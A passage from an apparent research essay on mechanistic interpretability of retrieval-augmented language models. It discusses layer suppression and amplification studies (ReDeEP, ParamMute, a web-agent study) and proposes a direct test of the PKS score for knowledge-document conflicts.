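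The layers are easy to switch back on. With their full output restored, the model did about as well as the ordinarily fine-tuned one on maths and better on the other two tasks. A RAG system could therefore suppress the layers only when it has a trusted document. It would still need to detect whether the task requires only reading, since a question about a financial report may also require calculation.

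### Tests that don't yet use the score

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) applies ReDeEP's tenfold amplification to an agent that operates websites and sometimes tries to use buttons or fields that don't exist. The study amplifies one feed-forward layer at a time and measures how the probability of a valid element changes. Most layers had a negligible or mild effect, so amplifying a single layer this much doesn't always disrupt a model. This somewhat weakens the suspicion that ReDeEP's result came only from general damage to the model, although Sun and colleagues amplified five layers at once.

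The exception was layer 20, which the study describes as helping the agent choose elements that exist. The study's formula subtracts the probability after amplification from the normal probability, so a positive value for layer 20 would mean that amplifying the layer made the valid element less likely. That would not support the claim that the layer helps.

Neither this study nor *ParamMute* selects layers by PKS. To test PKS directly, one could take questions where the document and the stored answer conflict, find the layers with the highest PKS at the answer, and replace their outputs with those from unrelated prompts. One could then do the same to low-PKS layers at a similar depth with equally long output vectors. If PKS measures recall that overrides the document, replacing the high-PKS outputs should change "Rome" to "Madrid" more often than replacing the low-PKS ones, without making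 the model worse at arithmetic or at questions where the document and the stored answer agree.
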